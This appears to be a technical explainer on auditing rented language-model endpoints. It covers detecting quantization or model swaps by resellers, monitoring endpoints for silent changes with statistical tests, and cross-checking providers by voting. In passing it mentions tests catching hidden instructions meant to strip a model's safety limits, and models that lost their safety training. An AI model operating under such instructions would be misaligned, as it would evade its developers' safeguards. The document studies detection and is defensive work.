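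Next, the tester finds where the endpoint's score falls among the trusted copy's 100 scores for that prompt. If the score is higher than 80 of them, its position is 0.80. When both models are the same, every position from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the 100 positions should be spread evenly. A model that more often produces words to which the trusted copy assigns low probability will have too many positions near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, measures how uneven the spread is.

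The researchers compared methods by averaging each test's power as the share of altered answers rose from zero to 100%. For three models quantized to 4 bits, average power was 39 to 64% for the rank test and 21 to 63% for the equality test. The rank test's average power was 86 to 90% for hidden instructions meant to remove a model's safety limits. It also detected fine-tuning and complete model swaps well. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, both tests detected the change little more often than they raised false alarms.

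Each method was allowed 100 requests, which the equality test used to get ten answers to each of ten prompts. Gao and colleagues had found that their test works better with more prompts, so this comparison probably somewhat understates its performance. Still, the rank test has the practical advantage of working with ordinary requests, without repeats. The missing space also didn't cause it to give a wrong result.

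### Replaying the provider's answer with Token-DiFR

Both tests treat sampling as noise. Token-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025, removes most of the noise by reproducing the provider's random choices. Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the tester knows the seed and the sampling method, the trusted copy should nearly always choose the same token.

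The tester feeds the prompt and the provider's finished answer into the trusted copy. This is faster than writing a new answer, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel. At each position, the tester adds the same random numbers to the trusted copy's scores and calculates

gap = highest total − total of the token the provider returned.

If the provider's token matches the trusted copy's, the gap is zero. Suppose the trusted copy's totals are 5.1 for "plough", 5.0 for "blower" and 2.0 for "salt". If the provider returned "blower", the gap is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it returned "salt", the gap is 3.1, and rounding is an unlikely cause. The tester averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with averages from honest runs.

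In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched the trusted copy's. Token-DiFR separated 4-bit quantization from honest output almost perfectly with about 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache, a much milder change, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Token-DiFR also detected a simulated bug in Llama 3.1 8B that picked 1% of tokens at random from the top few candidates, regardless of the model's probabilities. This is encouraging because faulty token selection caused two of Claude's problems in 2025.

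Different hardware makes subtle faults harder to detect. With the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard version of the method could not detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from a mix of chips, but it could when the provider and tester used the same chips and software. One honest setup for this model, with different serving software, differed from the reference about as much as an 8-bit KV cache did. The tester has to decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

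The main obstacle is access, because the tester needs the model's weights and the provider must accept a seed and use a known sampling method. No seed is needed at temperature zero, so anyone can already use the method on open-weight models, but this doesn't test the random sampling that most agents rely on. Karvonen and colleagues tried it on five public endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, with 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 output tokens per provider. The researchers give a few dollars per million tokens as a typical price, so testing each endpoint would cost a dollar or two, plus the cost of running the trusted copy.

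Groq's endpoint was close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's was close to an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably accounts for much of their difference.

A related method, Activation-DiFR, can detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens, but the provider has to send a compressed record of the model's internal calculations with each answer. A city would have to negotiate access to these records in its contract.

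### Fingerprints from one-word answers

A tester who doesn't have a model's weights can compare an endpoint with the developer's official one. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026) does this with questions such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Models tend to favour certain numbers, and these differ from model to model. In 30 attempts at the English version, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

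Bruckner used ten such tasks, each in four languages, for a total of 40 questions. The tester asks each question about 15 times at each endpoint and compares the answer frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the endpoints have no answers in common. The distance between the endpoints is the average divergence over all the questions.

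Bruckner tested the method on 165 models available through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. With all 40 questions, the *equal error rate* was 7.3%, meaning that at a suitable threshold the method rejected 7.3% of true claims about a model's identity and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With eight questions, or about 120 requests, the rate was 10.6%. Sixteen questions take 240 requests and cost between a fraction of a cent and a few cents, so this is by far the cheapest of these methods.

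That error rate is low enough for screening but too high to support an accusation. If one endpoint in twenty serves the wrong model, only about 40% of the endpoints flagged by the full set of questions will actually be serving the wrong model. The false claims in the trial paired each model with every other model, most of them from other families. A dishonest provider would more likely substitute a smaller model from the same family or a quantized copy, which should be harder to detect. The trial did not measure how well the method works on quantized copies.

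The method also requires models that can answer directly. Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning can't be switched off, because answers may be distributed quite differently after long reasoning. This rules out some of the models that agents are most likely to use.

### The audit of unofficial resellers

Unofficial resellers sell access to closed models, often to customers in countries that the developers don't serve. The resellers use their own accounts and don't disclose where they send requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. It compared three popular ones in depth with the official endpoints, testing eight models on each.

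The worst result was for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. The official endpoint answered 83.82% correctly, while all three resellers scored about 37%. On a set of legal questions, the same model's accuracy dropped by 40 to 43 points. Other models lost much less accuracy. One reseller's average loss on science and mathematics tests was 2.64 points.

Zhang and colleagues identified the models with LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of queries and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. The researchers also tested LLMmap on six of their own endpoints, where they knew which model was running. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At those rates, it would wrongly flag about one of 24 honest endpoints, so chance is a poor explanation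 for 11 mismatches.

At two resellers, LLMmap matched endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But LLMmap always picks the closest model it knows, and these matches were much looser than the official GPT-5 endpoint's match with GPT-5. The evidence that the resellers' endpoints weren't behaving like GPT-5 is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were running GLM-4-9B.

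Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose MedQA score collapsed, still matched its claimed identity at all three resellers. A changed setting or a fault before requests reached the model may have lowered its score. The similar scores across resellers suggest a common cause, but the audit couldn't establish one. At one reseller, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points below the official endpoint on a mathematics competition, yet it passed both LLMmap and the equality test on the same competition's questions. An auditor who checked only the model's identity would have missed this drop in performance.

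Known-answer tests can miss substitutions too. The model one reseller sold as GPT-4o mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. On graduate-level science questions, the real GPT-4o mini scored 44.6% and Qwen scored 42.9%, so a customer who used only that test would probably not have noticed a swap. The difference was larger on competition mathematics, where they scored 14.4% and 3.3%.

### Why a difference is not proof of harm or deceit

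An equality test checks whether two models behave differently, and with enough samples it can detect differences too small to matter. In the 2024 audit, the Llama-3.1 8B endpoints of Fireworks, Amazon and Perplexity all failed the test. On 20 programming problems, they averaged 68%, 52% and 6% correct, compared with 67% for the trusted copy at 32-bit precision. Fireworks' endpoint showed no measurable loss, while Perplexity's was practically useless for programming. These scores are rough, since the trusted copy scored only 39% at 16-bit precision, which the researchers had accepted as an honest setting.

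In that audit, the distance between an endpoint and a local version explained about 39% of the variation in how far apart their programming scores were. But it doesn't show which is better, and some endpoints that differed from the trusted copy scored higher. The effects of quantization also vary. When Cai and colleagues reduced Llama-3 models to 8 bits, the 70B model's score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 78.2% to 77.8%, while the 8B model's score on mathematics problems fell from 20.4% to 15.2%. To find out whether a difference matters for the city's contracts, the auditor still needs to test the endpoint with questions about contracts.

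A difference doesn't prove deceit either. The missing space and the old chat templates were software differences, and SiliconFlow had advertised its 8-bit version. Even respectable providers can differ when they serve the same model. Bruckner compared 34 such pairs of providers and found that ten were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. One of the ten pairs was Microsoft's Azure and OpenAI, both serving GPT-4.

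A close match with one particular cheaper model is stronger evidence of substitution than a general difference, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it doesn't show what the operator intended. The simplest innocent cause is that the endpoint and the trusted copy received different prompts, so before drawing any conclusion, the auditor should compare the number of input tokens the endpoint reports with the trusted copy's count for the same request. Gao and colleagues did this before their audit and found that the standard template for Llama 3.1 added the current date, while the providers' templates did not. They switched their own copy to the older template so that the prompts would match.

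## Watching an endpoint for changes over time

When the city rents a closed model directly from its developer, there is no trusted copy to compare it with. The auditor can still compare the endpoint with its own past behavior by recording its answers to a set of requests, sending the same requests later and testing whether the answers differ.

A check that runs all year has to be cheap. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) report in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that an earlier project, DailyBench, scored five models on a benchmark four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their own method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint.

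### Log probability tracking

An ordinary reply shows only the tokens the model picked. Some endpoints also report *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the 5 to 20 most likely candidates for each token. If a token's probability falls from 60% to 58%, an auditor with log probabilities can see the drop directly, as a fall from −0.51 to −0.54, but one who sees only text needs about 9,500 replies from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

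The readings vary a little because the rounding effects that change answers at temperature zero also shift the probabilities. Over two weeks, GPT-4.1's log probabilities for one prompt fluctuated around steady averages, so the test compares averages.

The auditor sends the one-letter prompt "x" and asks for one output token with its log probabilities. After ten such requests in each of two periods, a program averages each candidate token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the program fills in the lowest value on that list. It then takes the absolute difference between each token's two averages and averages these differences across all tokens.

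Suppose three tokens average −0.51, −1.20 and −2.90 in March and −0.55, −1.10 and −3.00 in April. The differences are 0.04, 0.10 and 0.10, which average 0.08. A permutation test shuffles the 20 lists between the two months to check whether chance could easily produce a difference that large.

A single-letter prompt works because fine-tuning and similar changes usually alter weights throughout a model, so they affect the model's answer to almost any prompt. When Chauvin and colleagues tried prompts of up to 33 tokens, detection improved by only about one percentage point.

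### Sensitivity and cost

The researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the test can detect. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models, 290 in all. Some versions were trained further on between 1 and 512 examples. Others had random noise added to their weights, or had between 0.1% and 100% of their weights removed.

The table compares log probability tracking with two other tests, a set of 100 algebra questions and Model Equality Testing. The detection score is the chance that a test gives a higher reading for a changed model than for an unchanged one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

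| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 a year |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 a year |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 a year |

The uncertainty ranges of the top two scores overlap, so log probability tracking's small lead over the algebra questions could be chance, but the difference in price is clear. Log probability tracking was also much better at detecting deleted weights. It reliably detected the loss of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra questions worked only when at least one in 16 was deleted, and the equality test only when at least half were.

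All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights. TinyChange has no quantized models, although quantization is one of the changes a customer has most reason to suspect. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one reply per prompt each hour, so at 14 cents a year it takes ten hours to collect ten new replies to a prompt.

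The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. Of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that answered a test request, only 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also restrict requests for very short outputs. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

### Suspected changes at 189 endpoints

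Chauvin and colleagues then sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 readings with the 24 before it, and flagged a change only if the difference was both large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average.

Even this strict rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. That is about one change per endpoint every 14 months. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none.

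Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. This is probably only partly because most of the endpoints served such models. If all the endpoints from OpenAI, xAI and Azure served closed models, the yearly rate was about 0.3 changes per endpoint for closed models and 1.1 for open-weight ones. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still alter the copy it serves or the software around it.

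The researchers had no independent record of real changes to check their results against. In June and July 2025 they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes was probably trivial. On a Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a small change to the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens.

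### Border Input Tracking

Most endpoints return only text. For these, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for *border inputs*, prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

A model gives each candidate token a score, and the serving software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A low temperature therefore magnifies small differences. Suppose "plough" and "blower" have equal scores, and an update raises the score for "plough" by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "plough" rises from 50% to 50.5%, which is very hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50% to 88%. But if "plough" had already led by a full point, its probability at the low temperature would have been almost 100% before and after the update.

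For two leading tokens, the researchers' general formula reduces to

(signal-to-noise ratio)² = p(1 − p) × d² / T²,

where p is the probability of the first token, d is the change in the gap between the two scores, and T is the temperature. When this quantity doubles, the tester needs about half as many replies. In an exact tie, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4 as the temperature falls, so the ratio grows without limit. If one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T² does, and the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues call this split a phase transition, because near zero temperature a prompt is either extremely sensitive to a small change or useless for detecting it.

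Rounding creates some exact ties, which in theory should almost never occur, and batching can change which option wins a near-tie. A healthy model may therefore give different answers to the same border input, even at temperature zero.

That makes border inputs easy to find. The tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three tries reveal both 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two tries. A fourth try would save requests overall only if more than three-quarters of all prompts were border inputs.

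The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs. Each later check sends every input three times, 15 requests in all, and measures how far the mix of answers has moved. The tester averages this shift over the five inputs because, even when the endpoint hasn't changed, an input whose answers split evenly between two options will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks. All five inputs will do so in the same check only about 0.1% of the time.

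On an expanded TinyChange with nine models, this method reached a detection score of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. A version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero scored 0.61 for the same cost and 0.88 for $67.

The researchers searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and on 76% after 2,000. The share rose to 78% when they included models that have to reason before they answer. About 69% of the endpoints had the five border inputs that the standard check uses. The method covers many more endpoints than log probabilities do, but the study left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, which excludes many of the most capable models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because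 the tester couldn't see the first token.

A border input for one model is seldom useful for another. Compared with other prompts, a border input at one provider had 2.4 times the odds of being one at another provider of the same model. Across different models, the ratio was only 1.07, so the auditor may have to search for new prompts after a model changes.

In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, so an agent that kept requesting the old model would have received answers from the new one. The researchers counted a change only if the readings were steady for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after, so this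 trial could not have found a fault that lasted only an afternoon.

### False alarms from testing every hour

An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year. At a 5% false alarm rate, it will raise about 438 false alarms a year on a stable endpoint, more than one a day. At 0.1%, it will raise about 9, but an auditor who watches ten endpoints will still get almost 90. A stricter threshold may also miss a small lasting change, because no single reading is extreme enough to cross it.

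It is better to let evidence add up from one check to the next. A *cumulative-sum chart*, which factories have long used to monitor production, does this with the formula

new sum = max(0, old sum + y − k),

where y is the number of standard deviations by which the latest reading exceeds its normal average. The allowance k, often 0.5, pulls the sum back towards zero while nothing is wrong. The chart raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit, often 5. A second sum tracks readings that are too low.

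*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, works through an example in which the average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading. The next five readings are 1.95, 1.89, 1.86, 1.14 and 1.43 standard deviations above normal. None reaches 3, the usual alarm threshold for single readings. But the chart's running sum starts at 0.14 and climbs to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, so the chart raises an alarm at the fifth reading after the change.

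The chart takes an average of 10.4 readings to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, while the single-reading rule takes 43.9. For a shift of three standard deviations, the single-reading rule is slightly faster, at 2.0 readings against 2.6. With these settings, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 465 readings. That may suit a factory that takes one reading a day, but hourly readings would produce about 19 false alarms a year, so the auditor would need a higher alarm limit. These figures assume independent, normally distributed readings whose mean and standard deviation the auditor already knows.

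### Tests that stay valid however often the auditor looks

Sequential tests can limit false alarms without assuming that results follow a bell curve. One kind treats testing as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it after each check by a number that depends on the result. If nothing has changed, these multipliers must average no more than 1, so the auditor can't expect to profit. The chance that the money will ever reach 20 units is then at most one in 20, even if the auditor looks after every check and never stops.

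*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, gives a formula for turning p-values into such multipliers, the simplest form of which is 1/(2√p). A p-value of 4% multiplies the money by 2.5, and a p-value of 64% multiplies it by 0.63.

The review also reports simulations of a school trial in which a reading app had no effect and the data were checked 100 times as they accumulated. Stopping at the first p-value below 5% gave a false positive in 37.6% of trials, whereas a betting test with a threshold of 20 did so in about 2%. However, the betting test was less powerful. When the app did have a small effect, the betting test had detected it in 21% of trials by the time each group had 200 pupils, compared with 52% for a single test planned for that point.

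For long-term monitoring, the bets need one adjustment. The money tends to shrink while the endpoint is healthy, and after 30 healthy days it would typically be down to about 0.003 units. A new fault would have to make up that loss before it could trigger an alarm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by topping the money up to 1 before each bet whenever it has fallen lower:

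new total = multiplier × max(old total, 1).

The table shows how this might work for an endpoint that changes after the second day.

| Day | p-value | Multiplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 3.54 | 8.84 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 11.0 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 2.89 | 31.9 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 3.54 | 113 |

With an alarm threshold of 100, the auditor learns of the change on day 7. Separate daily tests at the 1% level would have missed it, since no single p-value is that low. Shin and colleagues proved that a threshold of 100 gives an average of at least 100 checks before a false alarm. This guarantee is weaker than the one without top-ups, because a monitor that runs long enough may raise a false alarm. For hourly checks, a threshold of 8,760 gives an average of at least a year before a false alarm. Because the total grows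 by multiplication, reaching 8,760 takes only about twice as many multipliers of a given size as reaching 100.

The proof requires the multipliers to average no more than 1, whatever has happened before. Comparing every new batch with the same stored baseline can break this condition. If the baseline happens to be unusual, every later batch will look slightly different from it, and the total can grow even though nothing has changed. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for streams of text and images. Its guarantee holds strictly only as the baseline sample becomes very large, but in its experiments 30 examples were enough to keep false alarms under control. An auditor can collect a few hundred one-token replies, so there is little reason to use a small baseline.

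*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that applies this kind of betting to model endpoints. Every few hours it collects 800 short answers to a fixed set of prompts, compares them with a baseline and adds the result to the evidence so far. In trials with hourly checks, it detected a new model, different serving software and 8-bit quantization at the first check after each change. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The paper does not report how often the system raises false alarms over months on an unchanged endpoint, which matters because every comparison uses the same baseline.

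### What a detected change leaves unknown

None of these tests can show whether a change has made the model worse at the city's work. That still requires known-answer tests. A method that detects a single step of fine-tuning will also detect improvements and many changes that no customer would notice. One way to reduce such alarms is to test something that matters to the user and ignore small differences. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a betting test that scores each answer, for example for toxicity, and lets the tester set how large a shift to tolerate. With the tolerance at zero, the test needed hundreds of prompts to detect models that had lost their safety training, and it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. But it measures only the size of the shift, so it reacts to a fall in toxicity as readily as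 to a rise.

The cause of a change is also hard to establish from outside. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm alone could not have distinguished this from a switch to a cheaper model. Some endpoints vary too much for an alarm to indicate a single change. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint for a Kimi K2 model triggered an alarm, while Moonshot AI's own endpoint for the same model triggered none. Leshin and colleagues point out that a provider may spread requests over different kinds of machines, which can make an endpoint permanently unstable.

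Faults that affect few requests can go undetected. Claude's routing error of early August 2025 affected 0.8% of requests, so an auditor sending one request an hour would have hit it about once every five days, which would barely have moved a daily average. A one-letter prompt also can't reveal a fault that appears only with long documents or only in the harness, where the Claude Code problems of 2026 occurred.

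The choice of baseline affects which changes the auditor can detect. Comparing each day with the day before can miss a slow decline, because no single step is large. A fixed baseline avoids this, but after an alarm the auditor has to decide whether to accept the new behaviour as normal. Stability Monitor accepts it automatically by making its latest sample the new baseline. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends more caution, since a change may invalidate error rates the auditor measured earlier. For instance, if the rented model misread 2% of test contracts before the change, the auditor can't assume it still does.

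A stable endpoint may have been faulty from the start. If a provider has served a quantized model since the first request, every later check will match the baseline. If the auditor records the baseline during a temporary fault, the alarm will go off when the provider fixes the fault.

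## Asking several providers and comparing their answers

Checking an endpoint against a second provider can reveal a fault that was present from the start, which checking it against its own past results would miss. If two companies sell access to the city's contract records, the harness can send the same query to both and compare the replies. The same check works for search tools and rented models, though their answers are harder to compare.

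### How many copies to ask

Let f be the largest number of copies that could be wrong about the same request. The number of copies the auditor needs depends on the aim.

| Aim | Copies needed | If one may be wrong | If two may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that some answer is wrong | f + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Find the right answer by majority | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Let the copies agree among themselves, with no trusted caller | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |

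If at most f copies are faulty, querying f + 1 copies guarantees at least one right answer, so any wrong answer will differ from at least one other. The auditor then knows that there is a fault but not which copy has it. With 2f + 1 copies, at least f + 1 are right, so the right answers are in the majority. The harness can stop waiting as soon as f + 1 replies match, since at least one of them must have come from a working copy.

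Both counts assume that working copies give the same answer, which is roughly true of databases but often false of models. They also depend on a realistic value of f. If three data companies buy their records from one supplier, a single mistake by that supplier makes all three wrong, and a vote among them won't reveal it.

### The three generals

The problem is harder when the copies must agree on an answer by exchanging messages, because some of them may have *Byzantine faults*. A component with such a fault may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different parties. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals around an enemy city who must all attack or all retreat, although some may be traitors.

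A commander gives orders to two lieutenants, Anna and Ben, and at most one of the three is a traitor. Loyal lieutenants must act alike, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both to attack, but Ben is a traitor and tells Anna his order was to retreat. Anna has heard "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from Ben, and she must attack because the commander is loyal.

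Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders Anna to attack and Ben to retreat. Ben honestly passes on his order. Anna has heard the same messages as before, so any rule that made her attack then makes her attack now. By the same reasoning, Ben obeys his own order and retreats, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently. Further rounds of messages don't help, because a traitor can keep the two situations looking alike.

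Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the commander's order to the other two and follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each of the others still has two true copies. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three orders and make the same decision. For f traitors, the smallest group that can always agree has 3f + 1 members.

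Anand and Pappas (2026) stress in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* that this result concerns worst cases. In a large enough group, some reliable procedure exists, but a badly chosen one can still fail. In a smaller group, a skilled enough traitor can defeat any procedure, though a less skilled one may fail.

Castro and Liskov made the idea fast enough for ordinary servers in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999). Their system runs 3f + 1 copies of a service. One copy, the primary, gives each incoming request a number and sends both to the others. The copies then exchange messages showing which request they received under that number, and each waits until 2f + 1 copies, including itself, report the same one. After a second round of messages confirms that enough copies have reached this point, the copies carry out the request and reply. The caller accepts a result once f + 1 replies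 match.

This works because any two groups of 2f + 1 copies share at least f + 1 members. At least one of those is honest, and an honest copy never confirms two different requests under the same number. If the primary stalls or cheats, the other copies replace it.

An agent that calls outside services rarely needs any of this, because its harness collects all the replies in one place. Competing providers are also unlikely to run such a procedure with each other. The harder problem returns when several agents must act alike on answers they obtained separately. For example, if the auditor's agent and the treasurer's agent both decide whether to freeze payments to a supplier, a faulty service could clear the supplier in one reply and flag it in the other. The simplest remedy is to send the query once and give both agents the same saved reply.

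*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for making agents reliable by repeating each step with several models, also arrives at 2f + 1 copies. It treats a model's error as a crash fault, in which a server stops. That number of copies is right for a caller that counts votes, but comparing errors to crashes is misleading because a crashed server returns nothing, while a mistaken model returns an answer that can win the vote.

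### Making the answers comparable

Two data services seldom return identical text. One may list a contract at "$1.2 million", signed on "3 April 2025", and the other at 1200000.00, signed on 2025-04-03. Before comparing the replies, the harness has to extract the same fields from each, such as the contract number, amount, currency and date, and convert them to one format. Ordinary code should do this where it can, because a model that extracts the fields may make the same mistake on both replies. The harness also has to keep a missing amount distinct from zero.

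Each field then needs a rule for what counts as a match. Contract numbers have to match exactly. Amounts need a tolerance because they may differ slightly through rounding or exchange rates. A tolerance complicates a vote, however. At 3%, 100 matches 102.5 and 102.5 matches 105, but 100 does not match 105. The harness can avoid this problem by taking the median and counting the answers close to it. If at most f of 2f + 1 numbers are wrong, the median lies within the range of the correct ones, however extreme the wrong ones are.

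For lists, the harness can count the items that appear in only one reply. Search tools legitimately rank pages differently, so it makes more sense to compare the facts the agent takes from the results, such as whether a supplier has been in court. Because live data changes, the harness should send both queries at about the same time and recheck any mismatch. Checking disagreements by hand for a few weeks will show whether the tolerances are too tight.

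Which second model to use depends on the fault the auditor is looking for. Two endpoints that serve the same open-weight model should misread the same clauses, so a lasting difference between them suggests a fault in how one provider runs the model. A statistical comparison with a trusted copy detects such faults more reliably. A different model can also catch the first one's misreadings, but the two will disagree more often when nothing is wrong.

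The auditor must also check that the sources are separate. Two search tools may use one index, and two model resellers may forward requests to the same host. Contracts and documentation sometimes name the supplier. When they don't, shared errors and gaps are good evidence. If two databases misspell the same company in the same way and lack the same three contract records, they probably copy from one source. Separate providers can also share a fault because they run the same software. The vLLM fault that stopped a Kimi model from calling tools could have affected every provider running that version, and a majority would then have agreed on the wrong behaviour.

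### Disagreement as an alarm, majority as an answer

When the providers disagree, the harness can ask a person to look or continue with the majority answer. Both methods work less well the more often the models make the same mistakes.

Suppose three rented models each misread 10% of contract clauses. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of clauses, and all three on 0.1³ = 0.1%. The majority is therefore wrong on at most 2.8% of clauses. The figure may be lower because two mistaken models can give different wrong answers and so not form a majority.

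Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from clauses that all three misread in the same way. All three are then wrong on 5% of clauses. On the other 95%, each model is independently wrong at a rate of 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, and two or more are wrong together on about 0.8% of those clauses. The majority is wrong on up to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%, of all clauses.

| Models asked | Wrong majority, independent errors (at most) | Wrong majority, half of errors shared (at most) |
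|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |

When models make the same errors, adding more of them soon stops helping. A vote of thirty would still be wrong on 5% of clauses, and the auditor might trust the answer more because all thirty agreed.

Shared errors also make a disagreement check less sensitive. If the auditor uses one model's answers and a second model only to check them, the second model disagrees with at least 90% of the first model's errors when the two models' errors are independent. When half the errors are shared, that falls to about 47%. In both cases, roughly half of the disagreements come from the second model's errors, so a disagreement alone doesn't justify discarding the first model's answer.

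A stricter policy accepts an answer only if all three models agree. If their errors are independent, this reduces wrong answers from 2.8% to 0.1%, and a person has to review 27% of clauses. If half of the errors are shared, wrong answers fall only from 5.8% to 5.0%, and a person still has to review 14% of clauses.

For an audit report, raising an alarm when providers disagree is usually better than taking the majority answer, because somebody can open the contract and settle the matter. Taking the majority answer is better when the agent can't wait for a person or when each answer matters little. Recording the rate of disagreement over time can also help reveal a change in one provider. If provider A normally disagrees with B and C on 4% of clauses, and this rises to 12% while B and C agree as often as before, A has probably changed.

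### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers have tried to make errors in different versions of a program independent. In *N-version programming*, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, separate teams write the same program from one specification. The system runs all the versions and takes a vote, which is useful only if different teams make different mistakes.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, without communicating with each other, each wrote a program that decides from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A later analysis found that a few kinds of mistake, mainly in difficult geometry, caused most of the joint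 failures.

Eckhardt and Lee had explained a year earlier why this should happen. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the probability that a newly written version fails on it. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

probability that both fail = (average failure rate)² + variance of the difficulty.

If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be only the first term, the square of the average failure rate. The variance can't be negative, so joint failures are more common than that unless every input is equally hard. Suppose models misread 55% of clauses in the hardest tenth of contracts and 5% elsewhere. The average is 10%, and its square is 1%. The variance adds 2.25 percentage points, so two such models are both wrong on 3.25% of clauses, more than three times the independent rate, even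 though neither copied from the other.

Littlewood and Miller replied in 1989 that the same inputs need not be hard for everyone. If two teams work by different methods, each method has its own pattern of difficulty. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a study of AI systems that check each other's software, gives the general formula:

probability that both fail = (average rate of A) × (average rate of B) + covariance of their difficulties.

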